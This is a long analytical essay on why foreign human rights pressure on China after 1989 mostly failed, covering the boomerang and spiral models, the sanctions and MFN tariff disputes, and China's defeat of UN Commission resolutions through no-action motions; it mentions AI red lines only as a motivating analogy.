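# Why transnational human rights campaigns against China have largely failed, and what this predicts for AI red lines

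## How were human rights campaigns supposed to change China?

China has faced organised foreign criticism of its human rights record since June 1989, when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Campaigners first focused on the killings and the arrests that followed, then also took up Tibet and political prisoners across the country. From about 2017 they turned to Xinjiang, the western region where the authorities detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a mass scale. The campaigners include Chinese, Tibetan and Uyghur exiles, organisations such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, journalists, members of foreign parliaments and some UN officials. Political scientists call such a group a transnational advocacy network, meaning people in several countries who share a cause and exchange information about it.

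Before 1989, Western governments largely exempted China from their human rights diplomacy, as Zhang and Buzan recount in *China and the Global Reach of Human Rights*. These governments knew about the atrocities of the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent political campaign of 1966 to 1976, and about the suppression of the Democracy Wall movement in 1979. After the Tiananmen crackdown, they imposed sanctions, sponsored critical resolutions at the UN and raised prisoners' names with Chinese leaders. The Communist Party still rules alone and still jails its critics. Newer campaigners want states to agree on AI red lines, which are uses or behaviours of artificial intelligence that an international agreement would prohibit outright. The human rights record matters to them because they too need concessions from Beijing that outsiders cannot easily compel.

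### The boomerang

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, two American political scientists, gave the standard account of how such campaigns work in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They started from people who can get nowhere at home. A citizen with a grievance against the police can normally try a court, a newspaper or an opposition party. Where the state controls all of these, activists may take a detour, which Keck and Sikkink named the boomerang pattern:

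1. A government blocks its own activists by ignoring their petitions, banning their groups or jailing them.
2. The activists send information abroad, such as names, dates and testimony, to organisations and exiles who share their cause.
3. Those allies publish the information and lobby their own governments and international bodies.
4. Foreign governments and international bodies press the offending government from outside, by public censure, by conditions on aid or trade, or by sanctions.
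5. The pressure lands back where the complaint began and gives the local activists more protection and more room to act.

E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes the route as "local-international-local". Scholars have since revised the idea, and *Beyond the Boomerang* (Pallas, Bloodgood and colleagues, 2022) offers a newer theory of transnational advocacy. But scholars judged the campaigns against China using the 1998 version and the larger model that grew out of it.

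South Africa under apartheid is the best-known case in which the boomerang worked. The government denied the black majority the vote and in 1960 banned its main political movement, the African National Congress. Exiles, churches and students carried the cause abroad. Foreign campaigners made the country a pariah, and foreign governments eventually imposed sanctions that reduced the state's resources. Facing mass protest at home as well, its leaders entered real negotiations with the opposition, and in 1994 Nelson Mandela won the first election open to all races. China sided with the campaigners and condemned how another government treated its own population. Zhang and Buzan quote its denunciation of apartheid as the "most barbarous colonialist and racist rule".

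### From repression to compliance in five phases

One round of boomerang pressure is seldom enough to change a government's behavior. In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink combined several rounds into a longer sequence, the spiral model. Risse's *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* reprints the book's opening essay, which he wrote with Sikkink. The book's contributors tested the model on eleven countries, including Chile, Guatemala, Poland, Kenya and Indonesia. They considered only core rights, namely the right to life and freedom from torture and arbitrary arrest. Campaigns over China have often asked for much more, including democracy and self-rule for Tibet.

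In the first stage of the sequence, the government represses an opposition too weak to threaten it, and the outside world may hardly notice. This stage can last a long time, because thorough repression also cuts the links that would carry evidence abroad. The next stage begins when a network gathers enough information to put the country on the international agenda, often after a massacre.

The government then responds with denial. In the model, this means rejecting both the particular charge and the right of foreigners to judge the matter, with officials calling the criticism interference in internal affairs. This may win them support at home, which makes the early stage of a campaign look counterproductive. Risse and Sikkink still count denial as a step forward because a government indifferent to human rights would not bother to reply. They also observed that governments at this stage almost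 never reject human rights outright and instead appeal to a rival norm, usually sovereignty. They consider getting a government past denial the hardest task a network faces. Success depends on how strong the network is and how vulnerable the government is to outside pressure.

If the pressure continues, the government makes tactical concessions, which are limited or reversible steps, such as freeing a prisoner or signing a treaty, meant to relieve that pressure. Its leaders need not have changed their minds about human rights. They want aid restored or isolation ended, and they think they are giving up little. The model assumes they are wrong, for two reasons. First, local activists use the small opening to organise, so the government soon faces pressure from its own citizens as well as from abroad. Second, officials who have begun to use the language of rights have to answer specific accusations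 in that language. Each justification draws a reply, and officials eventually find it hard to go back to saying that the subject is nobody else's concern. Risse and Sikkink call this self-entrapment, and suggest that authoritarian leaders fall into it because they believe that "talk is cheap".

The process is also most fragile at this stage, because the domestic movement may depend on a handful of people whom the government can arrest or kill. Risse and Sikkink cite the crushing of the Tiananmen demonstrations as an example. They add that such repression usually delays the spiral rather than stopping it for good. More than thirty-five years later, "delay" seems too optimistic, but they set no time limit, so China's history alone cannot refute their claim.

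Where the movement survives, the government either liberalises under control or falls, and human rights gain "prescriptive status", the model's term for when officials accept the norm as valid even though some of them still break it. A state meets the tests for this status if it ratifies the main treaties and their optional protocols, writes the norms into its constitution or laws, and gives citizens a way to complain. Its officials must also speak about rights in the same way to every audience and stop dismissing criticism as interference. China meets these tests only partly. It amended its constitution in 2004 to say that the state "respects and safeguards human rights", but it has signed the main treaty on civil and political rights without ratifying it, and its diplomats still complain of interference.

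The spiral ends in rule-consistent behaviour, when the police no longer routinely torture people and courts enforce the ban whoever is in office. Even this last step needs continued pressure, but foreign interest tends to fade once a government starts endorsing human rights and the worst abuses decline. Risse and Sikkink mention Mexico, Brazil and Turkey as countries where low-level abuse continued at this stage.

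Others expected trade and growth, rather than pressure, to change China. A richer China would have a larger middle class, which would demand the rule of law. Risse and Sikkink treated this as a rival to their own explanation and were not persuaded. In the 1960s and 1970s, Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay had the largest middle classes in Latin America, yet they went through the most repressive authoritarian rule in their history. China's growth since 1989, without a matching political opening, is at least as hard to reconcile with the idea.

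### What the theory needs, and what China may lack

Such a campaign can work only on a government that wants something outsiders can withhold. Sometimes that is money, and Risse and Sikkink expected governments that depend on large amounts of military and economic aid to give way sooner. But they put more weight on reputation. They argued that the countries most sensitive to pressure are those that care about their international image, which are not necessarily the poorest. Haiti's military rulers, for example, stayed in power through universal condemnation and economic collapse in 1993 and 1994 and left only when an invasion was imminent.

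No one can make that threat to China, which has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and a market that foreign companies want to enter. This makes it a poor target for material pressure, though its vulnerability to moral pressure is less clear. According to Zhang and Buzan, the Chinese government put considerable diplomatic resources into escaping the label of pariah after Tiananmen, so it evidently cared what others thought. But a government that cares about its reputation can try to influence its audience instead of improving its conduct, and Risse and Sikkink had little to say about governments with the means to do that on a large scale.

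The network also needs powerful allies who are willing to accept some losses. In the model, activists first have to shame Western governments into acting, by reminding them of their own principles and pointing out that they condemned one country but not another. A Western government risks little by pressing a small recipient of aid, but if it presses China it could lose export contracts, and it may soon need Chinese cooperation on other business.

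Campaigns also need evidence from inside the country. A state can keep it from them by controlling the press and deciding which foreign reporters and diplomats may visit a region. Risse and Sikkink noted that very oppressive governments sometimes escape international campaigns for this reason.

The model also relies on a mobilised domestic opposition. Foreign pressure can win tactical concessions, but in the model it takes domestic opposition to turn these into larger ones. Independent groups are weak under one-party rule in China, and this may be the most serious gap in China's case.

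None of the eleven countries in the 1999 book was a great power. Confidence in the model came from countries where aid donors, neighbours or trading partners had a good deal of leverage, though the model could still be right. That confidence also came from a hopeful period. In most of those countries, human rights gained prescriptive status between 1985 and 1995, and Risse and Sikkink wondered whether the timing was partly due to the spread of human rights institutions worldwide in those years, as well as to events in each country.

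### The UN bodies and their powers

Much of the pressure on China has passed through four UN bodies. The Commission on Human Rights, which met in Geneva until 2006, consisted of 53 governments that could pass a resolution criticising a country and appoint an expert to investigate it. The Human Rights Council, which replaced it, has 47 member governments elected by the General Assembly. The Council has the same powers, can also set up commissions of inquiry, and reviews every UN member's record in turn. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) consists of UN staff rather than governments. It gathers evidence and can publish its findings without a vote, but its staff need a country's consent to enter it. The Third Committee of the General Assembly, in New York, includes all UN members. It drafts human rights resolutions for the full Assembly, and groups of governments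 use its meetings to read out joint statements for or against a country. None of these bodies can punish anyone. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind all members, and China can veto them.

A condemnation in Geneva or New York therefore works by shaming the government it targets or by giving other governments a reason to penalize it. Some scholars doubted early on that the UN Human Rights Council, the newer body in Geneva, would manage even that. *China's Challenge to International Human Rights* (2019) quotes a 2011 assessment that the Council was failing in its mandate, above all in protecting human rights.

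### What would count as success

Keck and Sikkink proposed five measures of a network's influence, and they are useful here because they keep publicity apart from results:

- **Attention:** the issue reaches the public and the international agenda.
- **Words:** governments and international organisations change what they say about it.
- **Procedures:** institutions create new ways of dealing with it, such as regular talks or reporting duties.
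- **Policy:** the target changes its laws or decisions.
- **Behaviour:** officials treat people differently.

The China campaigns succeeded in drawing attention. Tiananmen and Tibet became familiar names to people who knew little else about Chinese politics. The Chinese government's language also changed. In 1991 it issued its first white paper on human rights, which praised the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the UN's founding statement on the subject from 1948, but ranked the right to subsistence above all other rights. Beijing thus adopted the language of human rights while setting its own priorities among them. In the mid-1990s, China opened regular human rights dialogues with Western governments. These became so important in Chinese foreign policy that one department of the foreign ministry was nicknamed "the Department of Human Rights Dialogues", according to earlier research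 cited by Zhang and Buzan.

Zhang and Buzan judge that ratifying treaties has had limited, perhaps negligible, effect on practice inside China, and they note a widespread view that the domestic record is getting worse. The 2004 constitutional clause on human rights is hard to classify. It formally changed the country's highest law and gave Chinese lawyers and scholars a legitimate phrase to argue with. But Chinese courts cannot strike down a law that violates it, so it is closer to a change in words than a change in policy.

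The campaigns have largely failed in the sense that they won attention, altered official language and created some procedures, but seldom changed what the Chinese state decides about its critics and minorities or how it treats them. There were exceptions, such as individual prisoners who were freed. No measure can make this judgment certain, because nobody knows how the government would have behaved without foreign criticism.

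### Where scholars have placed China

In a 2006 study, the Australian scholar Caroline Fleay compared the spiral model with Chinese practice from the campaign against "rightists" of 1957 and 1958 to the end of 2003. She found that the model explained many of the changes in that period, and that by the end of it China had reached the phase of tactical concessions. Her evidence includes legal reforms such as a 1994 prison law that put some emphasis on respect for detainees' rights, and 1995 laws that aimed to make judges, prosecutors and police more accountable. The 1997 criminal law shows that a concession can contain very little. It dropped the much-criticised category of "counterrevolutionary crimes" but replaced it with "crimes endangering state security", which it left undefined.

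Fleay's placement of China in the tactical concessions phase by 2003 seems to conflict with Risse and Sikkink's remark about Tiananmen, which treats 1989 as an interruption of that phase. They could both be right if China fell back after the massacre and later returned to it. Either way, the model predicts that China's domestic opposition would then grow and its officials would become trapped by their own promises, but about fourteen years later the mass detentions in Xinjiang began.

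*The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), which the same editors produced fourteen years after the original book, paid more attention to powerful states. Katrin Kinzelbach, a German political scientist, wrote its chapter on China, *Resisting the power of human rights*. According to GPPi, the Berlin research institute where she worked at the time, she argued that China is "a particularly hard case". Outsiders had tried training and technical help, incentives, and persuasion, and the Chinese government had found ways to counter each of them. She still found some progress of the kind the model predicts, even in these unfavourable conditions. Her chapter closes with the options left to outsiders when a state suppresses its activists at home and is powerful abroad.

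Fleay's main criticism is that the spiral model traces influence in only one direction, from international norms to the target state. The model doesn't account for a target that changes the norms or the bodies meant to enforce them, so it cannot explain how China gained so much influence over human rights enforcement. Kinzelbach (2013) describes how Beijing pressured other members of the Commission on Human Rights while it was making its concessions. A draft resolution on China was introduced repeatedly but never passed.

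## Why did the sanctions after Tiananmen fade?

At first, Western governments and Japan put material pressure on China. On 5 June 1989, a day after the army cleared Tiananmen Square, President George H. W. Bush suspended American arms sales to China and visits between the two countries' military leaders. On 20 June, as the reprisals continued, he halted other high-level exchanges and said the United States would try to postpone new loans to China from the World Bank and similar lenders. A week later the European Council (1989), the meeting of the European Community's heads of government, announced an arms embargo, suspended ministerial contacts and put off new cooperation projects. In July the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a *Declaration on China* in Paris, in which all the members agreed to postpone the World Bank loans.

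Japan, China's largest aid donor, went along with the sanctions reluctantly. It had promised China loans of 810 billion yen for 1990 to 1995. A secret paper from Japan's Economic Cooperation Bureau, *Document for the Vice Minister from the Aid Policy Division* (1989), advised holding the loans back for the time being while avoiding words such as "freeze" and "cancellation". It said that basing aid policy on the arrests and the military repression would be "going too far", but also warned that Japan could look like a country that cared only about its economic interests.

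The US Congress wanted to go further than Bush. In February 1990 it wrote his arms ban into law, along with bans on nuclear cooperation, on exports of satellites and police equipment, and on government insurance for American investors in China. The president could lift any of these bans if he judged that doing so was in the national interest.

| Measure | Start | First easing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
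| US arms sales and military exchanges | 5 June 1989 | 7 July 1989 | Arms ban still in force |
| US high-level exchanges | 20 June 1989 | Secret visit, July 1989 | Ended 30 November 1990 |
| Halt in World Bank loans | June–July 1989 | January 1990 | Lending above its old level by 1994 |
| Japanese loan freeze | June 1989 | November 1990 | Ended November 1990 |
| European ban on ministerial contacts | 27 June 1989 | October 1990 | Ended |
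| European arms embargo | 27 June 1989 | None | Still in force |
| US ban on nuclear cooperation | February 1990 | January 1998 | Ended January 1998 |
| US bans on satellites and police equipment | February 1990 | Satellite waivers from April 1991 | Still in law |

Bush began making exceptions to the sanctions within five weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997), a chronology for members of Congress, his administration let Boeing sell China four jets in July 1989, although their navigation systems had possible military uses. In October, Chinese officers went back to work at two American facilities that were upgrading a Chinese fighter. On 19 December Bush signed a law that barred the Export-Import Bank, a government lender, from financing trade with China, and waived the ban the same day. He also licensed the export of three satellites for launch on Chinese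 rockets, which gave American firms about $300 million in business.

Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, visited Beijing in July and December despite the ban on high-level exchanges. The White House kept the first trip secret until 18 December. Human Rights Watch (1990) accused the administration of voicing concern in public while privately trying to make up with the people responsible for the killings.

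American officials expected the dispute with China to be short. Three months after the massacre, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Easing Sanctions on China* reported that they had been careful to speak of "suspending" contacts and sales, to avoid any step they could not quickly undo. One senior policymaker did not expect China's leaders to last more than two years. But Li Peng, the premier most closely associated with the crackdown, remained in office until 1998.

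World Bank lending to China also recovered quickly. New lending fell from about $1.3 billion in the financial year before the massacre to $590 million in the year after it. In January 1990 the United States agreed to support loans for basic human needs, such as rebuilding after an earthquake. At its Houston summit in July, the G7 said it would consider other loans that could help reform China's economy. In 1994 the United States supported World Bank loans to China worth $1.62 billion.

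Japan had pressed the other G7 members to relax their sanctions. It ended its own freeze in November 1990 and released $902 million shortly afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan to Extend $975-Million Loan* (1991). When Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu visited Beijing in August 1991, Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party's general secretary, praised his efforts to get the G7 to ease sanctions, according to the Wilson Center's *Kaifu Toshiki’s August 1991 Visit to China*.

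The arms bans have lasted longest. The European Union's members have never agreed on what their embargo covers, and GRIP, a Belgian peace research institute, notes that each government interprets it for itself. The European and American bans block little trade. They also serve a military purpose, since the United States does not want to strengthen a possible opponent. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of lasting concern for human rights.

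### The yearly vote on tariffs

None of these measures touched ordinary trade, where China had much more to lose. In 1993 it sold the United States goods worth $31.5 billion, nearly a third of its exports. Those goods entered at low tariffs because China had most-favoured-nation (MFN) status, which, despite its name, the United States gives almost every country. *China’s Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* (Dumbaugh 1998), a history of the votes in Congress, reports that losing this status would have raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from about 7.5 percent to about 45 percent.

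Congress could threaten China's MFN status because of the Jackson-Vanik amendment, a 1974 law aimed at the Soviet Union. Under that law, a communist country could have MFN status only if it let its citizens emigrate or if the president waived the requirement. The waiver expired every July. The president had to recommend a one-year extension by 3 June, and Congress then had until sixty days after the expiry to pass a resolution against it. The law did not mention political prisoners or Tibet, but Congress did not have to give a reason for disapproving the extension.

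Nobody in Congress introduced such a resolution in 1989. By 1990, after Bush had vetoed or waived several of their China measures, members saw the annual deadline as a way to pressure both him and Beijing. In October the House voted 247 to 174 to revoke MFN and 384 to 30 to attach human rights conditions to it. Evidently many members wanted to threaten higher tariffs without imposing them. The Senate acted on neither measure.

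In 1991 Representative Nancy Pelosi introduced a bill that required China to account for and release people jailed for peaceful dissent during the Tiananmen crackdown. The bill also required significant progress on torture, press freedom and Tibet, and made demands about missile sales and trade. Both chambers passed a milder version, which Bush vetoed on 2 March 1992. The House voted 357 to 61 to override the veto, but the Senate vote of 60 to 38 fell six short of two-thirds.

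Congress tried again that summer with a narrower bill. If China failed to meet the conditions, only goods from state-owned enterprises would lose their low tariffs. The sponsors wanted to spare the private exporters of the southern coast, whom they considered some of the most Western-minded people in China. Opponents replied that customs officers could not tell which goods came from state firms. Bush vetoed this bill on 28 September, and the Senate fell seven votes short of overriding him.

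Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, had argued that renewal with conditions would be "tantamount to withdrawal", because American interests would then depend on what the Chinese government chose to do. But Bush needed at least a third of the Senate to sustain his vetoes, so he took a harder line on other disputes, opening investigations into unfair trade practices and authorising the seizure of textiles shipped in violation of quotas. Dumbaugh notes that China's leaders repeatedly passed up gestures, such as freeing some of the Tiananmen demonstrators, that would have strengthened his position.

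### Clinton's conditions

As a candidate, Bill Clinton accused Bush of coddling dictators and urged him to sign the second bill. In May 1993, as president, he issued the White House's *Executive Order 12850*, which extended MFN for a year and set terms for the next renewal. Two terms were mandatory: renewal had to promote freedom of emigration, and China had to be complying with a 1992 agreement on prison-made goods. The secretary of state also had to judge whether China had made "overall, significant progress" in five areas:

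- steps towards adhering to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights
- releasing and accounting for peaceful political and religious prisoners
- humane treatment of prisoners, for example by admitting outside inspectors
- protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage
- allowing foreign radio and television broadcasts into China

Pelosi and her allies welcomed the order and dropped their own bills. The House rejected a resolution to revoke China's MFN status by 318 votes to 105. Since the order did not define "significant" progress, most observers expected Clinton to find enough of it a year later.

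Relations deteriorated within months. In September China released Wei Jingsheng, its best-known political prisoner, shortly before the International Olympic Committee voted on Beijing's bid for the 2000 Games. The bid failed, and Chinese leaders blamed the US Congress, which had opposed it. In October China tested a nuclear weapon. By then Clinton had adopted a classified memorandum that recommended "comprehensive engagement" with Beijing. According to *States Monitoring States* (Kent 2001), an Australian study of outside pressure on China, senior officials had drafted the memorandum in July, only two months after Clinton signed the order.

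In February 1994 John Shattuck, the State Department's senior human rights official, met Wei in Beijing, and the authorities later detained Wei again. Secretary of State Warren Christopher's visit in March was humiliating. In May the administration secretly sent another envoy, Michael Armacost, who obtained some minor concessions that neither side announced. Kent argues that this let China keep looking defiant and gave Clinton an excuse to drop the conditions.

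By the deadline China had resolved the outstanding emigration cases and agreed to a procedure for disputes over prison labour. It had also freed some prominent dissidents, supplied information about Tibetan prisoners, endorsed the Universal Declaration and opened talks on the jamming of American broadcasts. But it was still arresting peaceful critics and repressing religion in Tibet. Its foreign minister had hinted at Red Cross visits to political prisoners, but none took place.

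On 26 May 1994 Clinton said that China had not made overall significant progress on human rights, but he renewed its MFN status and stopped making the yearly renewal depend on such progress. In the White House's *President Clinton Press Conference on Human Rights in China, 1994* (1994), he maintained that linking the two had been constructive but that "we have reached the end of the usefulness of that policy". He kept the remaining Tiananmen sanctions, banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition, and promised more broadcasts to China. In August the House rejected revocation by 356 votes to 75, two years after supporting it by 258 to 135.

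In 2000 Congress voted to make China's trade status permanent. Without the annual renewal deadline, Congress lost most of its influence over China policy, as the Congressional Research Service (2003) observed. By then the president could ease every remaining sanction without congressional approval.

### Why the threat lost its force

American exports to China grew from $4.8 billion in 1990 to $8.8 billion in 1993, but they were still less than a third of American imports from China. A tariff war would therefore have hurt China more. The United States nevertheless backed down, partly because of who would have borne the American losses.

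Those losses would have fallen heavily on a few large companies that knew what they stood to lose. China was Boeing's biggest customer and bought one in seven of its aircraft. When Jiang came to Seattle for a summit with Clinton in November 1993, he visited a Boeing worker's family. On the day Clinton announced his decision, newspapers reported that China was within weeks of ordering 50 more Boeing planes for $5 billion. Clinton said that exports to China supported more than 150,000 American jobs. The people who would have gained from the conditions were mostly Chinese and Tibetan prisoners, who had no vote in American elections.

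Chinese officials understood this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Knew U.S. Political Bottom Line*, an analysis published just after the decision. They received American business delegations like heads of state and left much of the lobbying in Washington to companies such as Boeing, AT&T and General Electric. Executives pushed hard for Clinton to meet a Chinese vice-premier in early May, and the meeting became one of the turning points. China also invited politicians to see its growth. Eleven members of Congress visited in 1992, and 61 visited in the year before the decision.

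The organised business lobby kept growing after 1994. Only a few dozen firms had lobbied on China's behalf in 1990, according to The Nation's *The New China Hands*. By 1997 the Business Coalition for U.S.-China Trade had about 1,000 member companies and trade associations and planned to visit every member of Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Business Coalition to Lobby for Closer Economic Ties to China*. Public Citizen's *Purchasing Power* put corporate spending on the 2000 vote at $113.1 million or more. Public Citizen, a consumer group, criticised that campaign, and its total includes political donations, which companies make for many reasons. The lobbying after 1994 helps explain why the conditions never came back, but it can't explain why Clinton dropped them that year.

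Competition from other countries strengthened the American companies' argument. While Clinton was handing Jiang a list of human rights concerns in Seattle, the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, was in Beijing with a group of business leaders to sign contracts worth $3.5 billion. The French prime minister led a similar delegation the following spring. In April 1993, Japan's prime minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, had also asked Clinton directly to keep China's MFN status, according to Japanese records covered in Jiji Press' *Japan's Miyazawa Showed Skepticism about China to Clinton*. Clinton conceded at his press conference that "no other nation agreed with us". If the United States had raised its tariffs alone, European and Japanese firms could have taken much of the lost business in China, and the Chinese government could have bought aircraft and telephone equipment elsewhere.

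Beijing could also see that Americans disagreed among themselves. Congress had wanted conditions and Bush had not. Kent finds that under Clinton the main division was between the administration and American business. *Ending the Confusion in U.S. China Policy*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that Clinton wanted both to gain from trade and to use it as a political lever.

A threat to raise tariffs puts pressure on a government only to the extent that the government believes it. In the spring of 1994 Chinese leaders had good reason to doubt that tariffs would rise, and China hardened its position before Clinton retreated. Kent attributes this hardening partly to a factional shift in power towards military leaders who thought engagement with the United States had brought little. The visible divisions in Washington would have helped them argue that China could refuse without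 being punished.

### Other reasons for the retreat

Some of the easing may have had more to do with Iraq than with trade. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States needed China not to veto Security Council resolutions against Iraq, and China let them pass. Its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, met Bush in Washington on 30 November, which ended the ban on high-level exchanges. Press reports at the time, cited by the Congressional Research Service, described the invitation as a reward. China's cooperation also muted American criticism for much of that year. But the Boeing exception, the first Scowcroft visits and the renewed World Bank lending all came before the invasion, so the Gulf War explains the end of the ban on exchanges much better than it explains the general retreat. In 1994, Clinton similarly needed China's help over North Korea's nuclear programme.

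China's economic boom explains the reversal in Congress better. In January 1992 Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, called for faster economic development, and growth surged. Kent finds that from about then Chinese leaders became more confident and more selective about what they conceded. They saw that Western countries with weak economies and high unemployment wanted access to the Chinese market. The boom helps explain why so many House members turned against revocation between 1992 and 1994, although the change of president also mattered, because many Democrats preferred to let Clinton handle the issue. The boom explains little about the concessions Bush made in 1989 and 1990, when China's economy was weak.

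American presidents also said that trade itself would make China freer. In 1994 Clinton argued that economic growth and foreign contact would advance human rights, and he pointed to Taiwan and South Korea. He probably believed it, but he had held much the same view when he imposed the conditions. When he announced them, he praised China's emerging middle class, mobile phones and fax machines (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1993). The belief made the retreat easier to defend, but on its own it can't explain why he changed course within a year. Miyazawa wanted to preserve China's trade status even though he doubted that the country would become democratic.

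The 1989 sanctions were also modest. They delayed loans, cancelled meetings and stopped arms sales, but Chinese factories went on exporting. This helps explain why China conceded little, but not why governments lifted the measures, since light sanctions should be easy to keep, as the arms bans have been. The measures that ended soonest were generally those that interfered with business or diplomacy.

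Yitan Li, a political scientist, offers a cultural explanation for why American sanctions on China so often fail. He argues that the countries imposing sanctions judge them by their own norms and overlook the target's. Clinton said something similar in 1994, when he suggested that no great nation wants to look as if it is acting under foreign orders. National pride may well have limited what Chinese leaders would do in public. But it changes slowly, so it probably doesn't explain why their willingness to make concessions rose and fell from year to year.

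### Would more time have helped?

Campaigners could reasonably argue that Clinton gave up too early. Kent found that Chinese concessions, mostly prisoner releases, clustered just before important dates, such as the president's decision on MFN, and declined after May 1994. The group Human Rights in China said at the time that trade sanctions seemed to be the only thing the leadership would respond to. China had also lifted martial law in Beijing in January 1990, while Japan's loans were still frozen and World Bank lending was only beginning to resume.

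Kent warns that so many things influenced China's decisions that nobody can measure the effect of MFN alone. In 1993, for example, China was also bidding for the Olympics and trying to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. China may have made fewer concessions later partly because the Olympic contest was over. Throughout the MFN years, the authorities kept taking new political prisoners while releasing others. In the spiral model, such releases are tactical concessions, and China could make more of them every spring without changing its laws or giving up control of Tibet.

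The arms embargoes are a limited test of whether sanctions work if they last long enough. They have lasted more than 35 years, and nobody can trace any improvement in China's treatment of its critics to them. But China could buy weapons from Russia and develop its own, so the embargoes hurt it much less than a 45 percent tariff would have. The United States never imposed that tariff, so nobody knows what effect it would have had.

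More time alone would not have produced the domestic opposition that the spiral model requires. Wachman (2001), in *Does the diplomacy of shame promote human rights in China?*, applied that model to China and concluded that progress had stalled. Wachman thought that without domestic opposition, public shaming might even backfire. Economic pressure has a similar weakness, since leaders who free prisoners to keep tariffs low can arrest others once the pressure eases.

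If Clinton had kept the conditions for several more years, and China had believed he would enforce them, China would probably have freed more prisoners before each deadline. Deeper changes in Tibet or the legal system would have required a much stronger threat, with Europe and Japan taking part. But in 1993 and 1994, European and Japanese leaders were asking Washington to keep trade open or signing contracts in Beijing.

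## How has China avoided condemnation at the United Nations?

After Clinton dropped the tariff threat in May 1994, the annual session of the UN Commission on Human Rights in Geneva became the main place where Western governments still pressed China in public. Even officials who disliked sanctions could support a resolution there, because it carried no penalty and joint sponsorship by many governments would make it harder for China to punish any one of them. China still fought every draft. Human Rights Watch's *Chinese Diplomacy, Western Hypocrisy and the U.N. Human Rights Commission* (1997), a study of three years of Chinese lobbying, explains that Beijing regarded the mere introduction of a draft as a major loss of face.

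Between 1990 and 2004, Western governments put forward eleven draft resolutions on China at the UN Commission on Human Rights. The Commission adopted none of them and voted on the text of only one.

### A vote on whether to vote

China's main defence was the no-action motion, a procedural proposal that a UN body not vote on a draft resolution. The Commission had to decide on the motion before it could consider the draft. If more members voted for the motion than against it, the Commission did not vote on the draft. A tie defeated the motion, and abstentions did not count. In the early years a friendly government, often Pakistan, proposed the motion on China's behalf, but later the Chinese delegation proposed it itself.

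The no-action motion made it easier for governments to help China. A government that voted down a resolution about torture might have to explain its objections, but one that voted for no action could say that it disliked confrontation and never mention torture. Human Rights Watch (1999) unsuccessfully urged the Commission to stop members from abusing the rule in this way.

| Year | For no action | Against | Abstaining | Outcome |
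|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 17 | 15 | 11 | Draft blocked |
| 1992 | 27 | 15 | 11 | Draft blocked |
| 1993 | 22 | 17 | 14 | Draft blocked |
| 1994 | 20 | 16 | 17 | Draft blocked |
| 1995 | 22 | 22 | 9 | Motion failed; draft lost by 20 to 21, with 12 abstaining |
| 1996 | 27 | 20 | 6 | Draft blocked |
| 1997 | 27 | 17 | 9 | Draft blocked |
| 1999 | 22 | 17 | 14 | Draft blocked |
| 2000 | 22 | 18 | 12 | Draft blocked |
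| 2001 | 23 | 17 | 12 | Draft blocked |
| 2004 | 28 | 16 | 9 | Draft blocked |

No government introduced a draft resolution on China in 1991, 1998, 2002 or 2003. After the 2004 vote, Xinhua's *China foils US' human rights motion again* (2004) reported China's eleventh victory since 1990. Most of these victories were narrow. The Commission had 43 members in 1990 and 53 from 1992, and in six of the ten years when the no-action motion passed, fewer than half the members voted for it. In 2000, if two members had switched from supporting the motion to opposing it, the vote would have tied and the Commission would have had to vote on the draft.

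The draft resolutions on China were mild. The 1999 draft asked China to ratify the treaty on civil and political rights "in the near future", improve the administration of justice and protect the identity of Tibetans, according to UN Watch's *The Commission on Human Rights passes a no-action motion*. The Commission was willing to censure other countries, including Afghanistan, Cuba, Iraq, Myanmar and Sudan, according to Millar's April 2000 report for Agence France-Presse. A week after that month's vote on China, the Commission also voted 25 to 7 to criticise Russia over its war in Chechnya. Russia, like China, had nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto, so those alone do not explain why China escaped censure. But Russia was then poor and in debt, and had much less to offer other governments.

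China did worse in the Commission's Sub-Commission, where individual experts, rather than governments, voted on China by secret ballot. The Sub-Commission passed a resolution on the Tiananmen killings in August 1989 and another on Tibet in August 1991. Bhuchung Tsering, a Tibetan campaigner who was in the hall for the second vote, recalls in the International Campaign for Tibet's *My take on the Joint Statement on Tibet at the UN* (2024) that there was near silence when the chair announced the result of nine to seven, with four abstentions. Two votes by a small group of experts are weak evidence, but they fit the view that many governments sided with China because they feared the consequences of openly voting against it.

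### The year the motion failed

China lost the procedural vote only once, in March 1995. The Commission then debated China's record and voted on a draft resolution from the United States, the European Union and Japan. Russia had helped to defeat the no-action motion but unexpectedly voted against the draft, which failed. With Russia's vote it would have passed 21 to 20.

The sponsors had started lobbying early for the 1995 vote. In December 1994 Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, raised the resolution in Zimbabwe, Gabon and Ethiopia, and the head of the American delegation phoned Latin American capitals. The lobbying achieved little in Africa, where Zimbabwe and Gabon voted with China, and Ethiopia supported the no-action motion and abstained on the draft resolution. Two of the votes that defeated the motion had local causes. The Philippines was in a territorial dispute with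 China in the South China Sea. Poland had abstained in 1994, reportedly because China had promised to support its bid for a Security Council seat. When China repeated the offer in 1995, a Warsaw newspaper exposed it, and Poland voted against China.

Beijing responded with a round of official visits. In late 1995 a vice-premier toured six countries in central and western Africa, five of them members of the Commission, and the head of China's parliament went to Egypt, another member. All six of these members voted for no action in April 1996. So did Uganda, which had just joined the Commission and, during the session, was promised $3.6 million for a national stadium. Peru, which had abstained until 1995, got a small grant and a $70 million loan in March 1996 and voted with China again. Russia abstained this time, and its president, Boris Yeltsin, received a warm welcome in Beijing two days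 after the vote.

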